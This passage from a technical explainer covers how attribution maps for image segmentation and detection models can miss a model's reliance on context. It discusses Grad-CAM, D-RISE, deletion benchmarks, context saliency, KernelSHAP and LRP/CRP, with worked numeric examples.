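Skip connections probably sharpen the peak. U-Net copies channels directly from its contracting path to its expanding path, so fine detail bypasses the low-resolution layers. The shortest of these routes passes through only a few layers, so each logit receives a contribution from a very small neighbourhood. This is an inference from the design. Luo and colleagues found that skip connections shrink the effective receptive field, but they studied residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output instead of copying channels across as U-Net does.

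Summing over the region then combines the peaks from individual pixels into the shape of the mask. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the region's map is the sum of its pixels' maps before any absolute values are taken. If every pixel's map had the same peak, centred on that pixel, the total would be the predicted mask with blurred edges. Real maps are less regular, but this part of the resemblance comes from the summation and would appear whatever features the model recognised near each pixel.

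For Grad-CAM and its relatives, the choice of layer can produce the resemblance on its own. U-Net's last step computes each logit as a weighted sum of the channels at that pixel, a_c(u) = Σ_k v_k A_k(u) + b, with fixed weights v_k and a constant b. If an auditor applies Seg-Grad-CAM to these channels, the gradient of the target score is v_k at every pixel in R and 0 elsewhere. Averaging it over all Z positions gives v_k · |R|/Z, where |R| is the number of pixels in R. The map is then

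L(u) = (|R|/Z) · ReLU( a_c(u) − b )

Apart from a constant and a scale factor, this map is the positive part of the logit map that determined the prediction. Seg-XRes-CAM with a window of one position gives ReLU(a_c(u) − b) inside R and zero outside it. If R is the predicted mask, the Seg-XRes-CAM map therefore stays inside the mask, even if the model depends heavily on context.

Vinogradova and colleagues found that a U-Net's attribution maps looked more like the logits and the mask the closer the chosen layer was to the output. They preferred maps from the bottleneck, the layer with the lowest resolution. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) also reports that maps from the final decoder layers of a U-Net were uninformative.

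*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) sums the logits over the predicted mask and applies Grad-CAM to the final decoder channels. It presents the resulting maps as highlighting regions that contribute to the polyp's segmentation "rather than background artifacts". If those channels feed the output layer directly, as in U-Net, the maps would look much the same even if the model relied on the background.

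D-RISE uses no gradients and no chosen layer, but its similarity score favours the object in another way. The score includes the IoU of the two boxes, so it falls when a pattern covers the parts of the object that determine the box's edges. Context that affects only the class does not change the IoU. In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, the map showed that an umbrella's handle had caused the detector to draw the box too large.

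The cosine factor may also miss such context. Suppose a detector's class scores need not add up to 1, and covering a dog lowers "frisbee" from 0.9 to 0.5 while the next class stays at 0.05. The cosine similarity between the scores before and after is still 0.999, because it compares their proportions, not their size. The drop would register only if O′ fell too. This follows from the formula, but it is not known how often it hides context in practice.

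### A worked example of diluted context

Suppose an image has four object pixels in a row and twelve context pixels, all with an input value of 1. The model computes the logit of each object pixel as 0.8 times that pixel's value, plus 0.1 times the value of each neighbouring object pixel, plus 0.025 times the value of each context pixel. A pixel at the end of the row has one neighbour and a logit of 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2. A middle pixel has two neighbours and a logit of 1.3. The target score, the sum of all four logits, is 5.0.

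The model is linear, so each input's attribution is its value times its weight, summed over the four logits. An end pixel contributes 0.8 to its own logit and 0.1 to its neighbour's. A context pixel contributes 0.025 to each of the four logits. Suppose also that a rival class has a logit of 1.1 at every object pixel, whatever the context.

| | End object pixel | Middle object pixel | Context pixel |
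|---|---|---|---|
| Summed attribution | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Logit with context | 1.2 | 1.3 | not computed |
| Logit without context | 0.9 | 1.0 | not computed |

The twelve context pixels together supply 1.2 of the 5.0, or 24%. But a heatmap colours each pixel separately, so each context pixel appears at only a tenth of the peak brightness, and the map shows a bright object on a nearly dark background. If the auditor sets the context pixels to 0, all four logits fall below 1.1 and the model changes every label.

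A second model ignores context and instead adds a constant 0.3 to each logit. It has the same logits and the same attributions on the object as the first model, but its context pixels score 0. Removing the context changes none of its labels, so its map correctly resembles the mask. But hiding values below 0.2, the threshold Hasany and colleagues used for their cut-outs, makes the two models' maps look the same.

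Context is harder to see in the attribution map when it is spread over more pixels. With 1,200 context pixels, each with a weight of 0.00025, the total influence on each logit is still 0.3, but each pixel's attribution falls to 0.001. Grass, water or road around an object could be spread this widely, whereas a tap is compact enough to stand out.

The total attribution outside the object distinguishes the two models, since it is 24% for one and 0% for the other, but it doesn't show whether the dependence is harmful. If the rival's logit were 0.8 instead of 1.1, the context would still supply 24%, but removing it would change no labels. In a real network, positive and negative contributions can also cancel out, so the total is less reliable than in this linear example.

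Neither map shows which feature the model recognised. The 0.9 on an object pixel could come from a cow's coat, its outline or a patch of brown. An auditor can look for faint context by searching only the object's surroundings, and can look for separate features by tracing relevance through individual channels.

### Whether people notice an unknown cue

The example suggests that attribution maps can fail to reveal a dependence on context. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on image classifiers by adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They called a model reliant if adding the cue to images of other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10%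 of the time for every cue.

They then compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. On images with the tag, plain gradient maps of models that relied on it scored 0.65 for hand X-rays and 0.71 for dog photographs, so the maps did highlight the tag. Maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56 and 0.76 on such images. The normal models' maps were slightly closer to the ideal on the dog photographs, so a highlighted cue is not enough to show that a model relies on it.

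Reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect, and none of the attribution methods revealed it reliably, even though Adebayo and colleagues knew where to look. They describe blur as a cue that is not visible in the way a tag is. Blur also covers the whole background, so dilution may have contributed, but their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

An auditor who does not know the cue may have only images without it. On such images, maps from models that rely on the cue and maps from normal models had an SSIM of 0.32 to 0.42 with each other for three of the four attribution methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not expose an unknown cue. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The conclusion is still reasonable for most audits, because an auditor rarely has a normal copy of the model for comparison,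 and a map cannot highlight a cue that is not in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disagrees and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating for a reliant model was 4 among people who saw no explanation. It was 3 among those who saw attribution maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The maps seem to have made people more cautious without leading them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user chooses.

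Petsiuk and colleagues had more success with a planted cue in a detector. They put a coloured dot on the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant in the training images and trained YOLOv3 on those images. When they moved the dot to an empty part of a test image, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot in the top left corner. But the dot was compact, they knew what to look for, and their test images contained it. Adebayo and colleagues also found maps useful under those conditions. The tap above the sink is better evidence that a map can reveal something nobody was looking for, though the tap was also compact and appeared in the same place in most images.

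### Scoring maps by their overlap with the object

Researchers often judge an attribution map by how well it matches the object. One such test, the pointing game, counts how often the map's brightest pixel lies on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues report results on it but warn that the test assumes the model uses only the object. A faithful map of a model that relies on context will therefore lose points.

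Their own results show that a method can do much better on overlap without doing much better on every test of faithfulness. The brightest pixel lay on the object in 85% of D-RISE maps but only 52% of plain gradient maps. Yet the two methods were almost equal on a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how quickly the detection disappears. D-RISE scored 0.044 and plain gradients 0.046, where lower is better. D-RISE had a clearer advantage on an insertion test, which adds the highest-scoring pixels to an empty image first. It scored 0.56 against 0.46, where higher is better.

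Another common check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones. When Petsiuk and colleagues did this, D-RISE maps became unintelligible, so the maps do not merely trace the edges in the image. But the check cannot detect a map that repeats the prediction, because random weights destroy the prediction too.

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, published a benchmark in March 2026 that replaces visual judgement with deletion tests. It starts from the average probability of class c inside the annotators' mask R:

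s = (1/|R|) Σ_(u in R) p_c(u)

The benchmark covers the 20% of pixels inside R that the map ranks highest, replacing them with a mean value, and computes the score again (s_in). It does the same for the 20% of pixels outside R that the map ranks highest (s_out). The results are the target deletion drop (TDD), the off-target deletion drop (ODD) and a leakage ratio:

TDD = (s − s_in) / s

ODD = (s − s_out) / s

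Leakage = |ODD| / |TDD|

A better method has a higher TDD and a lower |ODD|. Sakib and colleagues regard a high |ODD| as a sign of "undesired sensitivity" to pixels outside the object. On three convolutional networks, they tested four methods: Seg-Grad-CAM, a form of Seg-XRes-CAM, occlusion on a grid, and their own combination of the last two. Occlusion had the highest TDD and the lowest |ODD|, though its high TDD is partly expected because the test is itself a form of occlusion. The combination had a higher TDD than Seg-XRes-CAM in all 17 runs.

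|ODD| would penalize a faithful map of a model that depends on context. This is inferred from the formula, and a variant of the worked example illustrates it. In this variant, two of the twelve context pixels carry all of the context's influence, with a weight of 0.15 each, and the average logit replaces the average probability. The score is 1.25, and the highest-ranked 20% of the context comes to two pixels. A faithful map ranks the two influential pixels first, and covering them lowers the score to 0.95, so ODD is 0.24. A second map is identical on the object but ranks two irrelevant background pixels first, so its ODD is 0. Both maps have the same TDD, so the benchmark scores the second map better even though it is wrong about the context.

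ODD also does not measure how much credit a map gives to the background. A map that scores the background at 0.9 gets the same ODD as one that scores it at 0.001 if both rank the pixels in the same order. A map that brightly highlights regions the model never used can have an ODD near 0, because covering them changes nothing. ODD can therefore miss the fault for which Hasany and colleagues criticised Seg-Grad-CAM.

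In the benchmark, Seg-XRes-CAM's off-target value on Pascal VOC was about 2.565 with DeepLabV3, compared with 0.265 and 0.116 with the other two networks. Sakib and colleagues attribute the high value to an effect specific to DeepLabV3. A probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so a value above 1 means that covering the background raised the score in at least some images. If the score rises from 0.02 to 0.40, ODD is −19, and a few such images can dominate an average. They may be images where the surroundings misled the model, like the cow on the road. An auditor would want to look at these images and would need the sign of ODD to find them.

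A large |ODD| means that covering pixels outside the object changed the model's confidence inside it, which is more direct evidence of context dependence than a bright spot on a heatmap. This sensitivity is undesirable in applications where the object alone should determine the label. |ODD| could therefore still help to compare models, as long as the attribution method is held fixed and the auditor checks that the covering itself did not cause the change. Using |ODD| to rank attribution methods is a problem, because a map then scores better for missing a dependence that the model really has.

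A fairer way to rank methods would be to apply the usual faithfulness check to the background alone, comparing the highest-ranked pixels there with the same number of random ones. In the example with two influential pixels, a random pair lowers the score by 4% on average, while the faithful map's top pair lowers it by 24% and the other map's by 0%. This reverses the order of the two maps.

A copy of the mask is another useful baseline. De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues (2025) used one in *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design*, which studies models that learn a new class from a few annotated example images. They used attribution maps to estimate which pixels of the examples had influenced the prediction, and scored the maps with deletion and insertion tests. Most of the standard attribution methods they adapted did no better than a noisy copy of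 the annotators' mask, which contains no information about how the model works. This baseline is unusually strong for few-shot models because they receive the mask as part of their input, and it may be easier to beat in ordinary segmentation. It is easy to include, and if a method cannot beat a copy of the predicted mask, the test provides no evidence that its maps add anything to the prediction.

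## Searching only the surroundings for evidence

Sakib and colleagues count it as a fault when covering part of the background changes a prediction, but an auditor looking for context bias wants to find those parts. Grid saliency, which Hoyer and colleagues introduced in 2019, can search for them. It explains a segmentation model's prediction in a chosen region of the output. Its context version, context saliency, keeps the object visible while it searches the rest of the image. The resulting map excludes the object, so high saliency on the object can't obscure faint saliency in the context, as it does in a summed map.

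### How the search works

Context saliency has four steps:

1. Choose a region R, usually the pixels that the model assigned to the object, and the class c to explain.
2. Replace everything outside R with a constant colour.
3. Lay a coarse grid over the image and give each cell a value between 0, which leaves the cell blank, and 1, which restores the original pixels.
4. Adjust these values by gradient descent to find the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the original prediction inside R.

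The grid of values is the map M, and the search minimises

M* = argmin_M  λ‖M‖₁ + ‖R ⊙ max(f_c(x) − f_c(x_M), 0)‖₁ / ‖R‖₁

with x_M = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ x_R

In this formula, x is the original image, x_R is the image with only the object left, and x_M is a mixture of the two. f_c gives the probability of class c at every pixel, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The term λ‖M‖₁ penalizes restoring context, and the sparsity weight λ sets the penalty per cell. The fraction is the average shortfall in probability across the region R. Because of the maximum, a pixel adds nothing to the shortfall once it reaches its original probability. Dividing by ‖R‖₁, the number of pixels in R, makes the shortfall comparable between large and small objects.

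Suppose a model gives every pixel of a cyclist a probability of 0.90 for "rider". The grid has twelve cells of context, and λ is 0.05.

| Context restored | Probability of "rider" | Cost of cells | Shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bicycle (1 cell) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Bicycle and road (2 cells) | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| All 12 cells | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

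The search keeps only the bicycle, because the road restores 0.02 but costs 0.05.

If blanking the surroundings had lowered the probability only to 0.88, no cell would have justified its penalty and the map would have been empty. Hoyer and colleagues consider an empty map a valid result, meaning that the model needs no context to label the object. In their street scenes, empty maps typically occurred for large, clearly recognisable cars and pedestrians. An ordinary gradient map can't show this as directly, because its values are nonzero at almost every pixel.

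The map can also be empty when the model depends strongly on context, if that dependence is spread thinly over many cells. Suppose that blanking the surroundings lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, and that each of the twelve cells restores 0.025. The penalty for including a cell is then twice what the cell restores, so the map is empty even though the context supplied a third of the probability. The auditor should check how far the probability remains below its original value before concluding that the object alone was enough.

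The map can also miss context when cues are interchangeable. If there were a second bicycle and either one restored the probability to 0.85, keeping both would barely raise it further, so the map would probably show only one. Context saliency identifies context that is sufficient for the prediction, but not necessarily all the context the model can use.

### A test with a planted bias

Researchers rarely know which context a model relies on in photographs, so Hoyer and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled the context. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection. One texture fills the digit, and two others fill the upper and lower halves of the background. The network has to segment the digit and identify it.

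In the unbiased version, all 25 textures are equally likely with every digit. In the biased versions, one digit always has a particular texture in a randomly chosen half of its background. Other digits never appear with that texture when the bias is strong, but sometimes do when it is weak. Hoyer and colleagues combined ten digits with five textures and trained U-Nets on both versions of each combination.

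They first confirmed that the networks had learned the bias. On unbiased test images, the IoU for the biased digit fell, and it fell further with the strong bias. They then computed maps on biased test images and scored them with two measures:

Detection = ‖C ⊙ M‖₁ / ‖C‖₁

Localisation = ‖C_bias ⊙ M‖₁ / ‖C ⊙ M‖₁

C is the context, the area outside the digit, and C_bias is the biased half of the image, which contains the telltale texture. Detection is the average value of the saliency map over the context, and should be high only for the biased digit. Localisation is the share of the context's total saliency that falls in the biased half. If the context has twelve cells and the map's values add up to 3 in the biased half and 0.2 in the other, detection is 3.2/12, or 0.27, and localisation is 3/3.2, or 0.94. A map spread evenly over both halves has a localisation of 0.5.

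Context saliency had an average localisation score above 0.9 for both strengths of bias. Hoyer and colleagues compared it with three gradient methods, counting only the pixels outside the digit. The methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients (which averages them over copies of increasing brightness). All three scored near 0.5, no better than guessing.

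Integrated Gradients detected the bias about as well as context saliency, but it also scored high on unbiased digits. An auditor would so need a threshold to separate biased from unbiased digits, which is hard to set when the bias is weak. Results for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad depended heavily on which texture carried the bias. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to gradients' sensitivity to fine patterns.

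The test suits context saliency in some ways. The cue fills half the image, and the boundary between the halves lines up exactly with the method's 4 × 4 grid. A small cue that straddled several cells would be harder to locate. But Hoyer and colleagues averaged the gradient maps down to the same grid, so resolution alone does not explain the gap.

The test also revealed a limitation of the method, which looks only for context that supports the chosen class. Networks biased on the digit nine became worse at segmenting fours in unbiased images, probably because the nine's texture sometimes appeared behind a four, but the maps did not show this effect.

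### Context in street scenes

Hoyer and colleagues next applied the method to DeepLabV3+ on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, with a grid of 16 × 32 cells. They used the annotators' labels to add up how much saliency fell on each class. As a baseline, they measured which classes surround each object, regardless of saliency. The saliency depended on more than which classes were nearby. Road, vegetation and buildings make up much of the area around riders, but the saliency for riders fell mainly on bicycles. For cars, there was less saliency on buildings and vegetation than in the baseline, and more on road, sidewalk and other cars.

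They then separated correct predictions from errors. The table shows the share of context saliency on three classes.

| Annotators' label | Model's label | Images | Bicycle | Building | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| Rider | Person | 67 | 10% | 24% | 13% |
| Person | Person | 217 | 3% | 22% | 12% |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 18% | 13% | 9% |

When the model labelled a rider as a person, the share of saliency on bicycles fell from 22% to 10%, and the share on buildings rose from 11% to 24%. Buildings also hold 22% of the saliency for people whom the model labelled correctly. The shares therefore seem to follow the label the model gave, as expected from a method that maps support for that label. Such a map would not show a bicycle that counts against "person", so the shares don't establish that the model made the error by overlooking the bicycle and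 relying on the buildings.

The position of the mislabelled pixels may also contribute. For errors, R covers only these pixels, and in one of the paper's examples they are the rider's upper body, while the model labels the legs correctly. The upper body is farther from the bicycle and often has buildings behind it. The error table has no baseline for the surroundings of these regions, so it can't separate the effect of position from a real change in what the model used. Removing the bicycle from images of correctly labelled riders would test directly whether the label changes to "person".

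These percentages are shares of the saliency that the method found, so they do not measure how strongly the model depends on context. Hoyer and colleagues left out empty maps and searches that ended with a shortfall above 0.1. This makes sense for comparing classes, but it removes the objects that needed no context and some whose context was too diffuse to recover. An auditor should report how many maps were excluded for each reason. Some of the remaining groups are also very small. For example, the statistics for cars labelled as motorcycles come from eight images.

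The method can also compare models. In examples from MS COCO, DeepLabV3+ relied more on context when its feature extractor was MobileNetV2, a small network, than when it was the more powerful Xception. Only the version with MobileNetV2 used the rails to segment a train.

### Unnatural images

Whenever an edit blanks the background, the fill colour itself may change the prediction. In the digit test, Hoyer and colleagues tried five shades for each image and kept the one that damaged the prediction least. This avoids mistaking the effect of low contrast between the digit and the fill for dependence on context, but it also makes the measured dependence the lowest of five estimates.

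Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how badly blank areas can mislead an image classifier. They blacked out small squares in photographs and ran a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the results. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, its wrong labels were largely unrelated to the content. It tended to predict classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of black squares. They also used eight different fill colours to make attribution maps with LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the effects. For the ResNet, maps made with different colours agreed with each other only slightly more than random maps did.

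Context saliency often blanks much more than a quarter of the image, but in one connected area instead of scattered squares, so the bias could be larger or smaller. Repeating the search with several fill colours would give some idea of its size. Jain and colleagues avoided the problem in a vision transformer by dropping the hidden patches from the input. A convolutional network needs a complete image, so this method won't work for most of the models discussed here.

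Missingness bias can also affect transformers if the auditor blanks pixels instead of dropping patches. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a vision transformer that changed its diagnosis from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of a brain scan, although the tumor remained visible. They reduced the bias by adding a linear layer to the model's output and training it to give masked images the same labels as the originals. This takes little compute, but it seems a poor choice for a context audit. If hiding the road regularly changes a prediction because the model relies on the road, the added layer will learn to undo that change too.

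Blanking can also help a segmentation model. Cutting along the edge of R leaves the object's outline against a flat background, and the network might recognise the object from that outline. An empty map would then result partly from the edit. Hoyer and colleagues excluded a thin strip along the edge of R from the shortfall, which keeps border errors out of the result but leaves the outline visible. A looser cut that includes a little background would test whether the outline helps, but it would also leave some context in place.

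*Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that blanking all the surroundings at once makes a model behave abnormally. Its method, PdCR, replaces one small patch at a time with crops from other images in the dataset and records the average change in Dice inside the region of interest. It can therefore find patches that harm the prediction, which context saliency would not report, as well as patches that help. On 50 images of skin lesions, 14.5% of patches helped U-Net and 14.8% harmed it. For TransUNet, which combines convolutions with a transformer, the figures were 27.9% and 36.7%.

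Most of these effects were small, and some of the near balance between help and harm may be noise. Like occlusion, PdCR can also miss a cue that appears twice. Still, the share of irrelevant patches varied widely across the 12 architectures that Jiang and colleagues tested. On the skin lesions, 71% of patches were irrelevant to U-Net, 35% to TransUNet, and 74% to Swin-Unet, a transformer that attends within local windows. Results from an older convolutional network are therefore a poor guide to how much context a newer model uses, and so is the fact that the newer model is a transformer.

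### Grid size, sparsity and cost

Hoyer and colleagues used coarse grids because a search over individual pixels can find adversarial patterns, which change a network's output without containing anything meaningful. They also set values below 0.2 to zero at every step to suppress stray activations, but they found that the final map still usually contained more than the important pixels. They ignored small objects because one cell of a coarse grid can cover a large area compared with a distant object in a street scene.

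Grid size and sparsity weight can greatly change how much of the image is kept. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024) presents a method derived partly from grid saliency. MiSuRe starts with the predicted mask and widens it until the model can reproduce most of its prediction from the visible pixels. It then removes as much as possible, including parts of the object. On MS COCO, the remaining area was 1.97 times the object's size with a 56 × 56 grid and 0.22 times its size with a 224 × 224 grid, although agreement with the original prediction was similar (a Dice of 0.77 and 0.81). On the finer grid, raising the sparsity weight from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the area from 0.33 to 0.06 times the object's size and Dice from 0.82 to 0.75.

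There is therefore no single answer to how much of the image a model needs. Many of the small regions on MS COCO followed the object's outline. The model may rely on contours, but a fine mask can also introduce a contour. For context saliency, Hoyer and colleagues found that λ controls a trade-off between detection and localisation, and that results changed gradually around their chosen settings. An auditor can vary λ and the grid and trust only the regions that appear across settings.

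MiSuRe took about 3.4 seconds per image for 100 steps, compared with 52 seconds for RISE and 0.07 seconds for Seg-Grad-CAM. Context saliency uses 80 to 100 steps, so it should take a similar time on images of the same size. But it needs a separate search for each object, and a street scene may contain dozens of objects.

### Choosing the units and the score

A grid cell in a street scene may contain half a bicycle and a piece of road. In medical scans, an auditor can instead divide the surroundings along organ boundaries. Brioso, Sichili and colleagues tested how the choice of division affects the explanation in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (April 2026). They trained nnU-Net, a widely used medical segmentation system, to find lymph nodes and the spleen in whole-body CT scans.

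KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide a score among parts of the input. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts. KernelSHAP approximates this average from a sample of combinations. Brioso and colleagues removed parts by setting them to the value of air. As parts, they compared whole organs, regular blocks that ignore anatomy, and blocks split along organ boundaries.

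They also compared four scores. Three reward agreement with the original prediction, and their maps looked similar. The fourth penalises voxels (3D pixels) that the model adds when parts are missing. With whole organs, its map was roughly the inverse of the others, so the same organ could count as supporting or opposing evidence, depending on the score. Splitting the organs showed that areas within one organ could have opposite signs, which a single value for the whole organ can't show.

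Brioso and colleagues call the fourth score a false-positive score, but it compares the new output with the model's original prediction rather than with the annotators' mask. An error in the original prediction therefore doesn't count as a false positive, and the scores that reward agreement treat it as correct. To explain a real false positive, an auditor should choose the wrongly labeled voxels as the region and look for what supports the model's prediction there.

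To test the maps, Brioso and colleagues removed parts in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. A larger gap is better. With Dice as the score, the gap was 0.84 for regular blocks, 0.20 for the split blocks and 0.15 for whole organs. They warn that this comparison is unfair because some regular blocks overlap the lymph nodes or spleen, and removing the target destroys the prediction. With the false-positive score, and after rescaling the curves to a common range, the split blocks had the largest gap at 0.67 and the regular blocks the smallest at 0.48.

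Context saliency avoids the overlap problem by never covering the object, and the same rule would improve a KernelSHAP audit of context. The remaining differences are harder to avoid, so two maps are comparable only if they use the same units and the same score. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one model and eight scans. Each explanation took 1 to 2.5 hours, even though the researchers reused earlier computations that a change did not affect.

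### From a region to a feature

In one of Hoyer and colleagues' street scenes, a pedestrian is pushing a stroller. The model labels the head, shoulders and arms as "rider" and the rest of the body as "person". The map for "rider" highlights the arms and the stroller's handles. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that the pose of the arms caused the error, and perhaps also that the handles look like a bicycle's. Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the map.

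The same uncertainty applies to the riders. A map that highlights a bicycle shows that something there supports the label, but it could be the wheels, the frame or a thin dark structure below a person's legs. Each would lead to different failures, since a model that relies on wheels might label a person behind a wheelchair as a rider, while one that relies on the frame might not. A finer grid would narrow down the location, but the reader would still have to guess which feature there the model used.

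## Splitting a prediction into concepts with L-CRP

L-CRP, which Dreyer and colleagues developed for segmentation models and detectors, divides the target score among the channels of a chosen layer. Each channel gets a number for its contribution, a heatmap, and a set of example images from which people can guess what it responds to. If a network encodes wheels and frames in different channels, an auditor can see which supported the "rider" label. L-CRP builds on the earlier methods Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides the score, and Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which traces one channel's part of it back to the image.

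### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

LRP starts with the target score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The amount that arrives at a pixel or a neuron is its relevance. In a convolutional layer, a neuron is one position in one channel. Neuron j adds up contributions from its inputs:

z_j = Σ_i z_ij, with z_ij = a_i w_ij

where a_i is the value of input i and w_ij is the weight that connects it to j. LRP sends the neuron's relevance R_j back in the same proportions, and each input adds up what it receives from all the neurons it feeds:

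R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

R_i = Σ_j R_(i←j)

The fractions z_ij / z_j add up to 1, so a neuron passes on all the relevance it receives. This property, called conservation, keeps the total the same in every layer. An activation function such as ReLU has a single input and a single output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. Most layers also add a constant, the bias, to z_j. The bias absorbs a share of the relevance, so the pixels' total can differ from the target score.

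Some inputs raise a neuron's value while others lower it. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1, so z_j is 2, and the neuron's relevance is also 2. The basic rule assigns the inputs 3 and −1, which accurately reflects their contributions to the sum. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9 and the neuron's relevance is only 0.1, the rule assigns 3 and −2.9, splitting a small relevance into two large amounts that nearly cancel. A deep network contains many such neurons, and they can fill the map with noise.

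Dreyer and colleagues compare three variants of the rule, which treat negative contributions differently:

ε rule: R_(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

γ rule: R_(i←j) = (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ Σ_i z_ij⁺) · R_j

z⁺ rule: R_(i←j) = z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺ · R_j

Here z_ij⁺ equals z_ij if the contribution is positive and 0 otherwise. The table applies the rules to the two neurons.

| Rule | Contributions 3 and −1, relevance 2 | Contributions 3 and −2.9, relevance 0.1 |
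|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.000001 | 3.00 and −1.00 | 3.00 and −2.90 |
| γ = 0.25 | 2.73 and −0.73 | 0.44 and −0.34 |
| z⁺ | 2.00 and 0 | 0.10 and 0 |

The ε rule prevents division by zero and otherwise changes almost nothing at this setting. A larger ε would reduce the noise, but it would also absorb relevance. With ε = 0.1, the second neuron's inputs would get 1.5 and −1.45, and half of the relevance would disappear. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the ε rule with a tiny ε gives practically the same map as multiplying each input by its gradient, so the map is noisy like other gradient maps.

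The γ rule favours positive contributions and becomes the z⁺ rule as γ approaches infinity. In its simple form, the γ rule can fail when z_j is negative. For example, contributions of 4 and −5 with γ = 0.25 give a denominator of −1 + 0.25 × 4 = 0. In the 2022 preprint, Dreyer and colleagues therefore use a version that favours negative contributions when z_j is negative.

The choice of rule also determines which kinds of context an auditor can find. If every layer uses the z⁺ rule and the starting relevance is positive, no pixel can receive negative relevance. A road that lowers the "cow" logit will then not appear in the map for "cow", however strong its effect. The ε and γ rules keep such evidence, so an auditor who suspects that the surroundings suppress a class should use one of them, even if the map is noisier.

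### Following one channel

LRP computes the relevance of every neuron on its way to the pixels, although an ordinary heatmap shows only the last step. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, use these intermediate values to explain image classifiers. Their method, CRP, has four steps:

1. Run the model, choose a target score and propagate its relevance back to a chosen layer.
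2. Add up the relevance at all positions of each channel. The sum is the channel's relevance, and the auditor can rank the channels by it.
3. Pick one channel and set the relevance of all others to zero.
4. Continue the backward pass to the image. The result is the channel's concept-specific heatmap.

In the formula, the third step is an extra factor:

R_(i←j)(x | c) = (z_ij / z_j) · δ_jc · R_j(x)

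where δ_jc is 1 if neuron j belongs to the chosen channel c and 0 otherwise. Layers without a chosen channel use the ordinary rule. If the layer carries all of the relevance, the heatmaps of its channels add up to the ordinary LRP map.

In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, a classifier recognises a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary map highlights the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe, but the individual channels show that the most relevant feature is the dotted pattern of the plumage. The ordinary map cannot show this because it adds together everything the network found at each spot.

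An auditor can also start with a region and find which channels matter there. This only requires summing each concept-specific heatmap over the region. For a context audit, the natural region is everything outside the object. Ranking channels by their relevance there can reveal a background feature that would not be among the most relevant channels overall.

A single channel can respond to a combination of things. Achtibat and colleagues describe a channel that responds to animals on branches and supports the class "bee eater", a colourful bird. Because this channel combines the object and its surroundings, splitting the prediction at that layer does not separate them. They traced the channel's relevance back through two earlier layers, where it divided among channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. If a channel's heatmap covers both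 the object and the background, an auditor can trace its relevance back in the same way.

### Choosing reference images by relevance

A heatmap locates a feature but does not identify it. For this, researchers usually collect the images that activate a channel most strongly and look for what they have in common. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel is most relevant to a chosen class, a method they call Relevance Maximization. It ranks the images in a dataset by

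T(x) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ)

where the sum runs over the positions of the channel, and θ specifies the class and any other conditions. The highest-ranked images become the reference images.

The two rankings can differ because a channel may respond strongly to something that plays no part in the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels in one classifier that responded to buttons. In an image of a remote control, the channels for round buttons supported the correct class, while a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, these effects were almost reversed. Activation alone would have suggested that the channels had the same role.

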